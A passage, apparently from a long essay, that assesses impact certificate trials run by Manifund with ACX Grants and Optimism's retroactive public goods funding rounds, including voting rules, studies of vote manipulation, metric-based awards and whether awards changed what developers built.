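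No one accepted an offer before the last round. In its 2024 account, Manifund explained that the judges valued only the work done so far, while owners also valued the work still to come, so holding on was always the better choice. The founders found the judges' comments useful. But monthly payments can shorten an investor's wait only if the price includes the project's prospects, which would require the judges to make predictions again. The judges also tired of the job. Fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month, and the final judgments came a month late.

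Manifund also added an automated trader, a program that would always buy or sell certificates at a price set by a formula. It increased trading, but every certificate became overpriced. Manifund suspected this was because people who thought a project was overrated could sell only if they already owned some of it. In such a market, optimists can fund contrarian research that most people dislike, but because the price leaves out the sceptics' views, it gives other investors very little evidence about whether the optimists are right.

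The most discouraging finding was that the best projects in the Community Fund had received no upfront money from investors. Their creators did the work first and collected the prize later. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

### Projects that Alexander had turned down

The 2024 ACX round came closest to testing whether certificates can fund work that a grantmaker has rejected. Alexander and his advisers gave 33 projects a total of $1.35 million in direct grants. About 140 of the other applicants qualified for the certificate market and expressed interest in it, and more than 50 eventually listed their projects. Investors gave 12 of these projects the minimum they needed, about $50,000 in total.

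When he launched the market, Alexander described several of these projects on Astral Codex Ten and explained why he hadn't funded them. His reasons varied a great deal:

- His advisers were split on whether language models could stand in for human subjects in economic experiments.
- He liked a platform to help migrants start small businesses but didn't feel able to tell whether it could work.
- He doubted that a study of psychosis in people with a rare genetic disorder would teach anyone much about commoner illnesses.
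- David Denkenberger wanted to convert a hybrid car into a generator that runs on wood, for use after a global collapse. Alexander didn't see how anyone besides Denkenberger would learn to do it.
- Someone proposed giving students in Bangalore copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction that has drawn many readers into the rationalist community. Alexander remembered that people had been angry the last time a charity paid for this, and didn't want them to be angry with him.

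At least three of the five reached their minimum funding, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*: the migrants' platform, the car and the books. So investors were willing to pay for projects that Alexander had refused to fund, including two he had refused for reasons other than doubt that they would work. For the car, he told investors that he would change his mind if he saw evidence that ordinary survivors could use the technique. He said of the books that if somebody else paid for them and evidence then appeared that they had done good, he could buy the certificate without looking crazy. Retroactive funding may therefore be easier for funders who are privately sympathetic to an odd project but worry that approving it in advance would hurt their reputation.

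But rejection by Alexander is a poor measure of how contrarian a project was. He funded about a tenth of his applicants and said that some of the rest might be excellent. Manifund explained the quality of the market by saying that the obviously good projects already had funding. Some of the remaining projects were excellent and some weren't, and investors had to tell them apart across subjects as unrelated as biotechnology and chicken law.

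The investors also differed from those in the theory. Manifund let anyone buy certificates but, to avoid the legal restrictions on stock markets, paid profits in credits that the owner could only give to charity, so nobody could get rich by spotting a neglected idea. When too few people came forward, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers, whom it called micro-regrantors, and gave most of them $500 each to invest. They directed about $17,000 from a single donor, a third of all the money in the market. Many wrote thoughtful comments on the proposals, and most of those who answered a survey enjoyed the experience. Some, however, strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit, and some found the auctions and valuations extremely confusing. Most projects needed far more than $500, so the micro-regrantors also had to find other investors before their choices could go ahead.

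In Manifund's other programme, regranting, a donor gives individuals a budget to hand out in advance as they think best. In 2023 Manifund sent about $2 million to projects through regranting and ordinary donations, compared with $45,000 through certificates. Three quarters of all its money went to technical AI safety. A researcher with an unpopular idea needs to convince only one regrantor, just as she would need only one investor. Unlike an investor, the regrantor doesn't have to predict what a panel will think of the results a year later. He also has less reason to be careful because he isn't risking his own money, though Manifund's largest regranting donor judged the grants somewhat better than expected.

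### What the retro funders paid

The four retro funders that Alexander had originally approached agreed to consider certificates from the 2024 market, as did the Animal Welfare Fund. Although the five together looked like the varied group of buyers that the first trial had lacked, Alexander warned that any particular project might have only one or two plausible buyers, because most of the funds specialize. He also said that new applicants could beat the certificates in open competition, and that he wouldn't buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price. An investor in a moderately useful project could therefore end up with nothing.

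Investors had paid about $50,000 at prices that valued the 12 projects at about $200,000 in total. On average, they would break even only if the funders also valued the projects at about $200,000. Manifund expected the funders to announce their prizes in 2025.

That year, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds*, Alexander asked his readers what to do about the certificates. He had promised to judge them by the same standards as new proposals, but now called this "meaningless/underspecified", because finished projects, unlike proposals, would already have succeeded or failed. He could ask his experts what the results were worth, or try to trick them into believing that each project was a new charity, but he didn't know how to do that.

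Manifund had already suggested treating a finished project as a proposal that was certain to succeed, though the experts would still have to decide how much they wanted the result. Alexander understandably found this hard, but his investors had bought their certificates more than a year earlier without knowing how he would value them.

In the autumn of 2025, Alexander announced 42 new grants in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) and added that he hadn't got to the impact certificates yet. There appears to be no public announcement since then of what he or the other four funders paid, if they paid anything, though one of the other funds could have bought a certificate and recorded it only among its ordinary grants. By October 2026, an investor who bought in the spring of 2024 and could have earned 10% a year elsewhere would need about 28% more than he had paid to make up for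 the wait.

This gap matters more than the disappointing numbers from the other rounds. The 2024 market showed that some refused projects can find early backers. The argument for certificates also depends on a retro funder later changing its mind about those projects, and the largest trial so far has no published result.

It offers even less evidence about AI research, although Alexander had expected AI safety proposals to be especially likely to reach the market. AI Safety Tokyo, a group seeking funding for its first year, and a public online test of whether people can tell a chatbot from a human both raised their minimums. A proposal to study how artificial general intelligence might disrupt the economy at the level of households and firms did not. A local group and a public test are both fairly easy for outsiders to understand, and neither is technical research that most of the field had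 dismissed.

### Chen's reassessment

By the spring of 2024 Manifund was less enthusiastic about certificates. It had struggled to interest investors and still hadn't found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions. After the first trial, Chen had begun to suspect that early projects might do better under an organisation like Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that chooses its companies carefully and then helps them.

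In 2026 Manifund's co-founder proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, and nobody signed up. He tells this story in *What happened to impact markets?*, an essay written after three years of trials. He accepts that the original plan, to prove the idea with a series of small demonstrations and then expand, didn't work. A small round takes nearly as much work as a large one. Somebody has to explain the system, recruit three groups of people who each want the others to commit first, and study every project closely enough to price it, even when only a few thousand dollars are at stake.

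Chen still thinks that impact markets are the best known way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. Markets coordinate tens of thousands of people and trillions of dollars in the technology industry, which no central planner could do, and he wants the same for AI safety as money from the AI boom flows into charity. He also hopes that language models will make it cheaper to price unusual projects. This is a reasonable argument about costs, since $20,000 of careful analysis is far too much for a $5,000 project but a small expense for a $5 million one. But cost wasn't the only reason the trials failed. Investors in 2023 misjudged what the funders wanted, and in 2025 Alexander found that he didn't know how to value the certificates he had promised to consider. Larger sums would give investors and funders more reason to solve these problems, but wouldn't make it easier to judge research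 whose value experts dispute.

In the meantime, he suggests that many founders could get most of the benefits by setting up an ordinary company. A small charitable fund would buy shares early. If the work turned out well, a large foundation could pay the company a prize, become its customer, or invest at a higher price and let the first backers sell. Company law already settles who owns what and how to divide the proceeds, so nobody would need to invent a new kind of certificate or explain it to investors.

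Shares also help someone with an unpopular idea because foundations are no longer the only possible source of profit. If the company in the earlier example sold its test for withheld answers to AI developers, its investors could do well even if every foundation thought the test useless. But relying on sales could also pull a company towards whatever its customers will pay for, and away from theoretical work or warnings that nobody wants to buy. A company whose only buyers are foundations is in the same position as the owner of a certificate.

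Alexander's list of open questions shows that shares bring complications for charities too. If ACX Grants invested, it would need lawyers, a plan for the profits and protection against founders who tried to dilute its stake. It might also hesitate to fund a competitor of a company it partly owned. He had no good answer for research groups that accept a donation as a nonprofit and later become a business, leaving the original donor with nothing while later investors get shares.

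Much of the AI safety work that Chen admires also takes place in nonprofits, which can't sell shares. He now plans demonstrations for them with pretend money, in which Manifund would publish its estimates of how much good different organisations have done and try to earn donors' trust. Manifund may begin by comparing funds that give to AI safety, leaving those funds to judge individual projects.

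## How Optimism's voters divided the money

Optimism earns fees when people trade and use applications on its network, so it has a direct interest in paying for the free software those applications have in common. Optimism points out that some of the people who make this software can't charge users without giving up their neutrality.

Optimism held six funding rounds between 2021 and 2024. They show how judges divide money among projects that already have results, on a far larger scale than Manifund's trials. The rounds pay projects directly, without investors or certificates, so they can't show whether anyone would bet on an unpopular project.

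| Round | Voting | Awarded | Projects funded | Voters | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oct–Nov 2021 | $1 million | 58 | 22 | Quadratic |
| 2 | March 2023 | 10 million OP | 195 | 69 | Mean |
| 3 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 30 million OP | 501 | 145 eligible | Median, at least 17 votes |
| 4 | June–July 2024 | 10 million OP | 230 | 108 | Capped median, based on metrics |
| 5 | Autumn 2024 | 8 million OP | 79 | 111 | Median within a category |
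| 6 | Oct–Nov 2024 | 2.4 million OP | Voters considered 20–30 in each of three categories | 138 | Ratings within a category |

Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) provides the number of voters in round 1. Most of the figures for the last three rounds come from Carl Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* and its sequels, the *RF5 edition* and the *RF6 edition*. Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which measures the use of free software and has received awards from Optimism.

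After the first round, Optimism adopted the principle "impact = profit", meaning that a project's earnings should equal the value it has created. Badgeholders were therefore supposed to give less to a project that had already made plenty of money elsewhere, but they never fully agreed on how to measure impact or profit.

### From ballots to awards

Under quadratic voting, each badgeholder spreads a fixed number of tokens across the projects. A project's score is the sum of the square roots of the amounts each badgeholder gives it, and its share of the money equals its share of the total score. Giving a project four times as many tokens only doubles a badgeholder's contribution to its score, so broad support counts for more than intense support.

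The mean rule in round 2 added up the tokens voters gave each project. A project needed only one supporter to receive funding, and all 195 projects on the ballot received some. Each of the 69 voters controlled about 145,000 OP, so a single voter could substantially increase a small project's funding.

In Round 3, a badgeholder could give a project anything from zero to 5 million OP or leave it off the ballot. According to *How to Vote*, the instructions for the round, leaving a project off expressed indifference and did not harm it. Optimism took the median of each project's votes and scaled the results to fit the 30 million OP budget. To qualify, a project needed at least 17 votes and more than 1,500 OP.

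A small invented example shows how much these details matter. Ten voters each have 100 tokens to divide 1,000 OP among three projects. Three specialists each give 80 tokens to a library for checking cryptographic proofs and 10 to each of two popular apps. The other seven don't understand the library, so they leave it out and give 50 tokens to each app.

| Rule | Library receives | Each app receives |
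|---|---|---|
| Mean | 240 OP | 380 OP |
| Quadratic | 185 OP | 407 OP |
| Median of the votes cast | 444 OP | 278 OP |
| Median of the votes cast, with a minimum of four | 0 | 500 OP |

The library does best under the plain median because the seven voters who don't understand it aren't counted. With a four-vote minimum, it gets nothing. Counting each missing vote as a zero would also leave it with nothing, because its median would be zero. A participant in *RetroPGF 3*, the forum discussion of the rules, warned that this could happen to most projects, including some that did very well on the ballots that listed them.

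The real minimum, 17 of 145 badgeholders, was less severe but equally abrupt, since a project would have received nothing even if 16 badgeholders had each given it the maximum of 5 million OP. In the ACX forecasting round, the median counted every judge who doubted a project, whereas doubters in round 3 could abstain. Abstaining didn't lower the project's median, but it also didn't help the project reach 17 votes.

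Optimism set the minimum number of votes to prevent a few badgeholders from colluding to enrich a project. One participant in the discussion proposed capping the award instead, at 30,000 OP for a project with 10 to 16 votes and 10,000 OP for one with five to nine. That would have kept some protection against collusion while still allowing specialised work to be funded. Another participant pointed out that badgeholders were being encouraged to specialise, which would leave projects from unfamiliar regions or technical fields short of reviewers.

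With a fixed minimum, small differences in familiarity also have a large effect on a project's chance of reaching it. If each of the 145 badgeholders independently had a 15% chance of knowing a project well enough to vote on it, the project would have an 89% chance of getting the required 17 votes. At 10%, its chance would fall to 28%, and at 5% to about one in a thousand.

Optimism's review of the round, *RetroPGF 3* (2024), describes applicants contacting badgeholders en masse. In a small informal poll, badgeholders reported receiving an average of more than 15 private messages each, and some felt that the round had become a popularity contest. Because badgeholders chose which applications to review, unfamiliar ones were less likely to reach the minimum number of votes. Of the 643 eligible projects, 142 got nothing, though some had enough votes and failed because their median was too low.

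### Two studies of the rules

Two papers from 2025 tested how easily people could manipulate these votes. The Optimism Foundation partly funded the first, *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* by Yu, Gao and colleagues. The paper proves that two voters with different favourites can both gain under quadratic voting if each gives half their tokens to the other's project. Each project then gets about 41% more votes from the pair than if both voters had given all their tokens to their own favourites.

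Median voting is vulnerable to extra low votes. In one of the paper's examples, four voters give a project nothing and four give it 100, so its median is 50. A ninth vote of zero reduces the median to zero but the mean only to 44.

Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters, 374 projects and invented preferences. They scored each attack by how much it changed the division of the money. When projects colluded to direct their supporters' votes, the score was about 0.25 under quadratic voting and more than 9,000 under both the mean and the median. They therefore recommend quadratic voting, with a changing group of voters so that people have less reason to trade favours.

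This gap is poor evidence for that recommendation because the simulated attacks weren't equivalent. In the paper's formulas, the attack on quadratic voting changes only the colluding supporters' votes. The attacks on the mean and median also cut everyone else's votes to almost nothing, which no group of applicants could do. The proofs are more useful because they identify weaknesses that voters could exploit.

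Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, examined whether voters do best by being honest. Suppose two voters are dividing money between two projects under the mean rule. One wants a 75–25 split and the other wants the second project to get everything. If both vote honestly, the first project gets 37.5%. If the first voter instead votes to give everything to the first project, it gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% that voter wants. Briman and colleagues found that all four of Optimism's early rules sometimes reward dishonest voting in this way.

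The proposed rule, majoritarian phantoms, adds imaginary votes to the real ones and takes the median for each project. The imaginary votes start at zero and rise one at a time towards the whole budget, until the medians add up to exactly the money available. An ordinary median rule has to scale its results to fit the budget, which a voter can exploit by lying, but majoritarian phantoms needs no scaling.

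Briman and colleagues compared the rules using artificial ballots and a simplified version of the round 4 data. Their rule best resisted bribery, the removal of voters and excessive influence by one person. On other measures, its advantage over Optimism's median rules was often small and not statistically significant. The quadratic and mean rules came closer to what the paper treats as the true value of the projects.

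That "true value" was a randomly generated set of preferences, which the researchers mixed with separate random preferences to produce each voter's ballot. So the simulation assumes that voters are roughly right and that their individual errors tend to cancel out. It can't show what happens when most voters make the same mistake, which is the case that matters for contrarian research.

Another result in the paper is more relevant to unpopular projects. Under a proportional rule, if a tenth of the voters give everything to one project, that project receives at least a tenth of the money. Of Optimism's first four rules, only the mean has this property. Majoritarian phantoms doesn't have it, but a related rule called independent markets does, and voters can't gain by voting dishonestly under that rule when there are more than two projects. A funder that wanted to protect minority opinions should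 probably prefer independent markets, even though Briman and colleagues recommend a different rule.

### Did visible work do better?

In round 6, Open Source Observer submitted a collection of reports and data analysis, including Cervone's studies of earlier votes, and, as a separate project, the much larger data infrastructure behind this kind of work. The reports received 88,000 OP, the highest award in the round, and the infrastructure received 36,000 OP. Cervone concluded that voters often reward visibility more than lasting impact.

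This is one recipient's comparison of its own two projects, and other explanations are possible. Round 6 rewarded contributions to Optimism's governance, and studies of voting fit that description more obviously than general data infrastructure does. Each badgeholder also voted in only one category, so different people may have judged the two projects. And Cervone's organisation provides the remedy he prefers, which is better measurement of impact.

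He also points out that Open Source Observer received 128,000 OP in round 3, when it was a few months old, but only 124,000 OP in round 6, after doing far more work. But round 3 had more than twelve times as much money to give away, so the organisation's share of the total rose from about 0.4% to 5%. That does not suggest that voters overlooked its growth.

Others had already worried about visibility in round 2, when the Optimism Foundation nominated people who had worked on EIP-4844, an upgrade to Ethereum, and suggested a share of the money for each. Several Ethereum developers objected. One thought that paying individuals this way would encourage "more visible and 'popular' work", and another wondered whether to start choosing tasks that would interest Optimism. The list also left out some people who deserved to be on it, even though Optimism's own team had been deeply involved in the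 upgrade.

In *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (2024), Cervone analysed 21,813 votes from round 3 and counted a project as well known if it had received at least 36. The median vote tended to be higher for well-known projects. This fits the visibility hypothesis, but it would also happen if projects became well known because they were good.

Drawing more votes could even hurt a project. Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them for more than 25,000 OP, but 31 small votes and a zero lowered its median. Aestus Relay received only 22 votes but had a high median, because few lukewarm voters had included it. The average badgeholder voted on about 200 projects, and the median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the whole round, which works out to roughly five minutes per project. Many of the small votes must therefore have reflected a quick impression.

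Opposition hurt projects more than lukewarm support did. Immunefi, which helps projects reward people for finding security flaws, received seven votes of at least 500,000 OP and six of zero. Its median was 130,000 OP, but would have been 165,000 OP with one fewer zero. Cervone found 33 projects with at least two votes at each extreme. Projects did best when they were well known and nobody disliked them, and contrarian research usually has neither advantage. But some of the zeros probably had nothing to do with the quality of the work, because badgeholders disagreed strongly about whether companies with venture capital should receive awards.

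A project's visibility also depends on who is voting. The top 30 recipients in round 3 were almost all tools and infrastructure for Ethereum as a whole, which most users of an app never see. The applications in the top 20% for generating network fees received only 5% of the money. The badgeholders knew the infrastructure well because many of them worked in the same community, so they could reward obscure technical work if it was familiar to them.

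### What the experts saw

Round 5 made it possible to compare expert and non-expert voters. Optimism classified 56 of the 111 voters as experts, including 27 guests, and 55 as non-experts. It assessed the existing badgeholders by their history on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also assigned each voter to one of three technical categories.

Experts and non-experts disagreed substantially about individual projects. The largest award, 235,000 OP, went to go-ethereum, software that many computers in the Ethereum network run. If only the experts had voted, it would have received 146,000 OP more. The experts largely agreed on which projects were best but not on how much they deserved. Non-experts agreed less on the best projects and spread their money more evenly. According to *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, voters who saw both sets of results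 preferred the experts' choices.

In round 5, experts wanted to give more than non-experts did to go-ethereum and Protocol Guild, two of the best-known projects in the field. A simple version of the visibility hypothesis would predict the reverse, with non-experts giving too much to famous projects. The non-experts' main difficulty seems to have been telling important work from average work, and they responded by giving something to nearly every project. Many experts did the same, and 80% of all voters funded every project in their category.

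The awards were very even, which is bad for ambitious work whether or not anyone is biased against it. The median project received 93,000 OP, about 40% of what the top project received. Suppose a team can choose between a safe project that will earn the median award and a long shot that will win the top award if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The long shot is worth trying only if it has at least a 40% chance of success, and few contrarian projects have odds that good.

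The evenness may also have encouraged teams to split their work into several applications, because even the lowest-ranked qualifying project in round 5 received 37,000 OP. Upnode received 62,000 OP in round 3 and 285,000 OP for three applications in round 5. Cervone's example, Nethermind, is weaker evidence. It received 248,000 OP in round 3 and 438,000 OP for two applications in round 5, but the average award rose by almost the same proportion, from about 60,000 to 101,000 OP.

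The most discouraging result for research was that awards varied least in the category for research and development on Optimism's own software. Cervone had expected them to vary most there, because a few breakthroughs should matter far more than everything else. Experts and non-experts also differed less than in the other categories, and he suggests that even the experts may have struggled to tell the projects apart. If specialists can't identify the most valuable software research after it is finished, paying for it later won't give anyone much reason to attempt a breakthrough.

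Round 6 reversed some of this. Only 12% of voters supported every project in their category, and the awards were less even, perhaps because the voting website now suggested a steep distribution by default. About 76 of the voters were randomly selected guests, whose preferences differed greatly from those of the regular badgeholders. The guests gave less to Optimism's main councils and commissions and more to other efforts. Snapshot was the only governance tool that no voter rejected. It is one of the most popular voting tools in cryptocurrency, but Optimism doesn't use it for its main token votes. The voters may have had good reasons for liking it, but the result is also consistent with their rewarding a familiar name.

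### Voting on metrics

Optimism had already tried to move away from impressions in round 4, which rewarded people who had built applications on its network and related networks. Open Source Observer scored every project on 16 metrics, such as the transaction fees it generated and the number of new users it attracted. Badgeholders voted on how much each metric should count, and the same formula applied to every project. For example, if a voter gave fees a weight of 60% and new users 40%, a project responsible for 5% of the fees and 1% of the new users would get 3.4% of that voter's ballot.

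The badgeholders no longer had to know 200 projects, and the average time they spent voting fell to two hours. Awards became much less even, with a median of 13,000 OP and the largest at the cap of 500,000 OP. By the earlier calculation, a team would choose a long shot that could reach the cap, even one with just a 3% chance of success.

*Retro Funding 4*, the official review, reports that 71% of the badgeholders surveyed considered this approach more accurate than reviewing projects one by one, and that 76% of the projects were taking part for the first time. This suggests that newcomers no longer needed to be well known to badgeholders, though Optimism also invited a different kind of applicant in round 4. In a survey of recipients, 41% said they hadn't applied earlier because they didn't know Optimism rewarded such applications.

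But somebody has to decide what to count. Voters gave most weight to transaction fees and to activity by "trusted users", addresses that probably belonged to real people. The official review describes several kinds of work that these metrics missed:

- Some applications create a new address for each user. These addresses had no history, so the model for identifying trusted users couldn't tell them from automated accounts.
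- Artists who sold work through a platform such as Zora couldn't claim the resulting activity, because the underlying code belonged to the platform. Zora passed on part of its award to them voluntarily.
- People who built websites or other interfaces for someone else's code had no reliable way to show how much of its use they were responsible for.

Open Source Observer considered metrics for efficiency and novelty but left both off the final list. The omission matters for unusual work, since a new method may have few users at first even if other developers later copy it. In a survey before the vote, badgeholders preferred rewarding the quality of a project's contribution to the network over its growth, by 39% to 16%. Yet quality metrics received only 9% of the weight in the vote, compared with 41% for growth. Cervone notes that only 38 people answered the survey and that the available quality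 metrics were weak.

Voters could still favour particular projects, because the website showed how each project performed on every metric and they could choose weights to match. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* argues more broadly that the metrics reduced the judges' workload but introduced selection bias.

### Voting on algorithms

In 2025, Optimism replaced its large occasional rounds with monthly payments. For Season 7, which covered work from February to July, it set aside 8 million OP each for developers' tools and applications. Badgeholders, who had previously chosen the weight of each metric, now chose one of three ready-made algorithms for each pool of money, as Cervone (2025) describes in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round*.

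The algorithms for tools used a map of which applications relied on which software. They passed credit from the applications to the tools those applications used and the developers involved. The winning algorithm, Arcturus, rewarded tools on which many other projects depended. The other algorithms gave more weight to fast-growing tools or to collaboration between developers.

This is an improvement for work that is useful but obscure. The algorithm can recognise a small library that a hundred applications depend on, even if it has no publicity and no fans among the badgeholders. But it can't measure the value of a tool that nobody has adopted yet. Badgeholders could have favoured newer tools but chose the algorithm that rewarded established ones.

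For applications, the winning algorithm was Goldilocks, which emphasised retention. It measured retention by taking the lower of a project's figures for the current and previous months. An application that grew from no users to 10,000 in a month would score zero for retention that month, whereas one that stayed at 5,000 would score 5,000. The rule protects Optimism from paying for brief bursts of activity, but it also delays rewards for applications that succeed suddenly.

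Optimism later concluded that these votes had been too abstract. According to *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8*, badgeholders struggled to understand how the algorithms differed, and many chose whichever one paid their favourite projects most. Optimism therefore ended the votes on algorithms and left the design to Open Source Observer, under the Optimism Foundation's supervision. Badgeholders would still vote on the budget and the kinds of work it should cover. Builders liked the predictable monthly payments, and some found the data more credible than personal opinions. But researchers whose work didn't fit the formula could no longer appeal to individual badgeholders for funding.

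Below the announcement, a developer whose team had worked on Optimism for two years asked whether the team should apply, since its software had few users and transactions. Another participant argued for funding governance and reputation software that doesn't produce large numbers. Their projects may not have been very valuable, but the algorithm would have treated them the same way if they had been.

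Metrics reduced the advantage of being well known to badgeholders, but they gave a new advantage to work that produces countable activity. This helps an ordinary application with many users and no reputation, but it could be worse than a vote for research whose value isn't yet apparent in anyone's behaviour. In round 2, a single badgeholder who understood such research could get it some money, whereas under metrics a project with no measurable use scores zero however many people understand it.

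## Whether Optimism's awards changed what was built

Retroactive funding can reward useful work that would have happened anyway. Optimism's awards are therefore evidence for the incentive only if the prospect of one led someone to build something that wouldn't otherwise exist.

An award can also pay for its recipient's later work. If a team uses the money to hire another programmer, the award has changed what gets built, but a grant of the same size would have done the same thing sooner. A rise in activity after a funding round therefore isn't enough to show that the promise of payment works as an incentive.

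### Developers before and after round 3

Open Source Observer, Cervone's organisation, first looked at the awards' effects when round 3 opened in November 2023. Its *Analysis on the 300+ OSS projects applying for RetroPGF 3* found that the vast majority of round 2 projects had about as much developer activity after the awards as before. Cryptocurrency was in a slump, so holding steady may have been an achievement, but the analysis had no comparison group. It also warned that market trends had probably mattered far more than the awards.

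In a later, fuller study, *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?* (2024), Cervone counted full-time developers at 315 open-source projects that had taken part in round 3. Someone active on more than ten days in a month counted as one full-time developer, and someone active on five days counted as half. He compared these projects with 852 that had never received retroactive funding and 176 that were applying to Optimism for the first time in round 4.

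| Group | Projects | Change in full-time developers over the year to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All round 3 projects | 315 | +13.9% |
| In every round since round 1 | 28 | +46.3% |
| In rounds 2 and 3 | 101 | +19.8% |
| New in round 3 | 186 | about +8% |
| First-time applicants to round 4, not yet paid | 176 | +18% |
| Never funded | 852 | −0.4% |

The round 3 projects did much better than those that had never received funding, and better than cryptocurrency as a whole, which lost about 11% of its full-time developers, according to the investment firm Electric Capital. But the applicants who had been paid nothing grew even faster, more than twice as fast as the projects that were new in round 3.

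The first-time applicants hadn't received awards, so awards can't have paid for their growth. The hope of an award might have encouraged it, but Optimism announced round 4 only about two months before the end of the year Cervone measured. A simpler explanation is that growing projects are more likely to apply for money. If so, some of the growth among the round 3 projects probably also reflects who applied. The 18% figure is uncertain because some applicants had only just published their code, which makes their earlier activity hard to reconstruct.

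Self-selection could also explain why projects with a longer history in the programme grew faster. Cervone suggested that the benefits of funding might accumulate, but also that round 2 nominations might have gone only to stable or growing projects. A project could appear in the longer-running groups only if someone kept it going and applied again. The growth rates also cover a full year, about half of it before the round 3 awards.

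Cervone then divided each project's award by the number of full-time developers it had before the round. Projects that received less than 5,000 OP per developer lost a little activity on average, while those that received more tended to gain. The relationship was weak, and some well-paid teams shrank. Part of it may come from how the ratio is calculated. If two of a team's four developers were away before the round, the award per developer would look twice as large, and the team would appear to grow when they came back.

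### Code published in time to apply

The clearest response to the prospect of money was that projects published their code. Round 4 required applicants to make their code public, and Cervone found that more than 50 projects did so in order to apply. Many of them had been running for months or years with their code hidden. Cervone also found a jump in first public contributions in May and June 2024, when applications were open.

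That timing is hard to explain without the funding round, so the expectation of payment did change behaviour. But most of the software already existed, and publishing it takes far less work than spending a year on a project that might fail. Optimism had also told applicants exactly what to do. The episode shows that people will meet a clear condition when money depends on it, much as inventors responded to the Royal Agricultural Society's announced prizes. It leaves open whether anyone will take on an uncertain project that no funder has asked for. Cervone also wondered whether some teams would keep their code public only long enough to qualify.

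Other signs of growth were even harder to attribute to the awards. Projects in round 4 handled between one and two million transactions a day by mid-2024, about twice as many as early that year. Most of the increase came from Base, a network built with Optimism's software, after the Ethereum upgrade EIP-4844. Activity was also rising on competing networks.

### Who earned the money in Season 7

Season 7 was a better test of whether awards work as an incentive, because Optimism paid every month under published formulas. Open Source Observer evaluated the season's two pools, each of 8 million OP, after five of the six monthly payments, when OP was worth about 54 cents.

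| | Developers' tools | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 242 | 325 |
| Recipients | 97 | 200 |
| Total paid in five months | 6.6 million OP | 6.6 million OP |
| Median award | 24,700 OP | 9,000 OP |
| Largest award | 356,000 OP | 330,000 OP |

The median award was 7% of the largest award for tools and 3% for applications, compared with about 40% in round 5. Awards this uneven should favour projects with a small chance of great success.

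The top awards for tools went to software that programmers had relied on for years, such as Ethers and Solidity. Just 38 libraries received 82% of the tools money, and a library qualified only if at least three teams building applications already used it. The median recipient was three and a half years old and had one or two active developers. The money reached useful work, since applications built with these tools were involved in about 45% of all transactions on Optimism's network and related networks.

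The evaluators estimated that rebuilding all the tools once would cost at least $26 million, and that having every application build its own would cost $862 million. They assigned 12% of the larger figure, or $103 million, to Optimism, based on its average share of the tools' known users. This is a reasonable way to show that the tools are valuable, but it doesn't measure what the awards achieved. Ethers would still have existed if Optimism had paid its maintainers nothing, and about nine in ten of the projects using it weren't built by Optimism's developers.

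Interviews with dozens of maintainers came closer to testing the incentive. The effect seemed strongest among people who maintained a tool alone and part-time. One said he wouldn't have touched his tool that year without the OP. For those already working on their tools full-time, the money mainly provided extra financial security. Companies included it in their growth plans, but the amounts varied too much from month to month for them to plan far ahead.

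These accounts are believable, but the people giving them had a reason to tell the funder's evaluators that the money mattered. They also mostly described maintenance. Many of the part-time maintainers didn't want their projects to grow beyond one full-time contributor, and the evaluators acknowledged that major advances often need large investments that a maintenance budget would never cover.

### New recipients and moving deposits

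The applications pool appears more open to newcomers, partly because some of its recipients were new only to the programme. About a third of its recipients had also received money in round 4, and none of the top five had been in that round's top five. The new recipients included Uniswap, which was one of the best-known exchanges in cryptocurrency but hadn't taken part in round 4. Financial applications holding at least $1 million in deposits made up about a quarter of the recipients and received more than half of the money.

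Deposits in the applications that applied rose by $800 million, or 21%, between January and June 2025. Nearly everything about that figure makes it difficult to credit to the awards:

- Without Uniswap and Morpho, a lending service, deposits would have fallen by $235 million.
- Deposits across the whole family of networks rose by only $417 million, so applications outside the programme must have lost about $383 million. Some customers had probably just moved their money from one application to another.
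- The formulas were public, so teams that expected to score well were more likely to apply.
- Other programmes were paying applications to attract deposits at the same time.

Transactions rose by 29%, but among the 100 best-paid projects, almost as many lost transactions as gained them.

The evaluators also compared what Optimism earned with what it paid out. In the first half of 2025 it earned 3,177 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and paid application builders the equivalent of 2,713 ETH, a ratio of 1.17. The ratio was up from 0.56 in round 4, even though revenue had fallen slightly, because Optimism paid fewer tokens and each was worth less ETH. The calculation counts all of Optimism's revenue, although users' direct transactions with the funded applications produced only about 6% of the fees on its networks. It also leaves out the tools pool, which cost about as much again. Including that pool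 would bring the ratio back down to about 0.6.

Teams with large, mature applications said that the awards didn't change their plans. Teams with younger applications were more likely to call the money decisive, and some had started using Optimism's metrics to decide what to work on next. This is some of the best evidence that the expectation of payment influenced what people built. That expectation pushed them towards whatever the formula counted, as the hypothesis that retroactive funding rewards visible work predicts.

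### From 87 million OP to a pause

The evaluations came out while Optimism was deciding how much to spend on Season 8. The first draft of the Optimism Budget Board's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, from July 2025, recommended 87 million OP for the next two seasons. That was about twice the previous year's spending in OP but only 10% more in ETH, because OP had lost much of its value.

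GFX Labs, a firm active in Optimism's governance, objected that 87 million OP was worth $47 million and wanted the board to show that paying builders was better than destroying the tokens. A contributor from the Optimism Foundation, writing in a personal capacity, proposed 5 million OP for Season 8 alone, partly because a programme designed to reward past impact makes it hard to trace a causal link between its awards and what happens afterwards. Another participant preferred a smaller budget to none, because recipients cared about consistency and a programme that stops is hard to restart.

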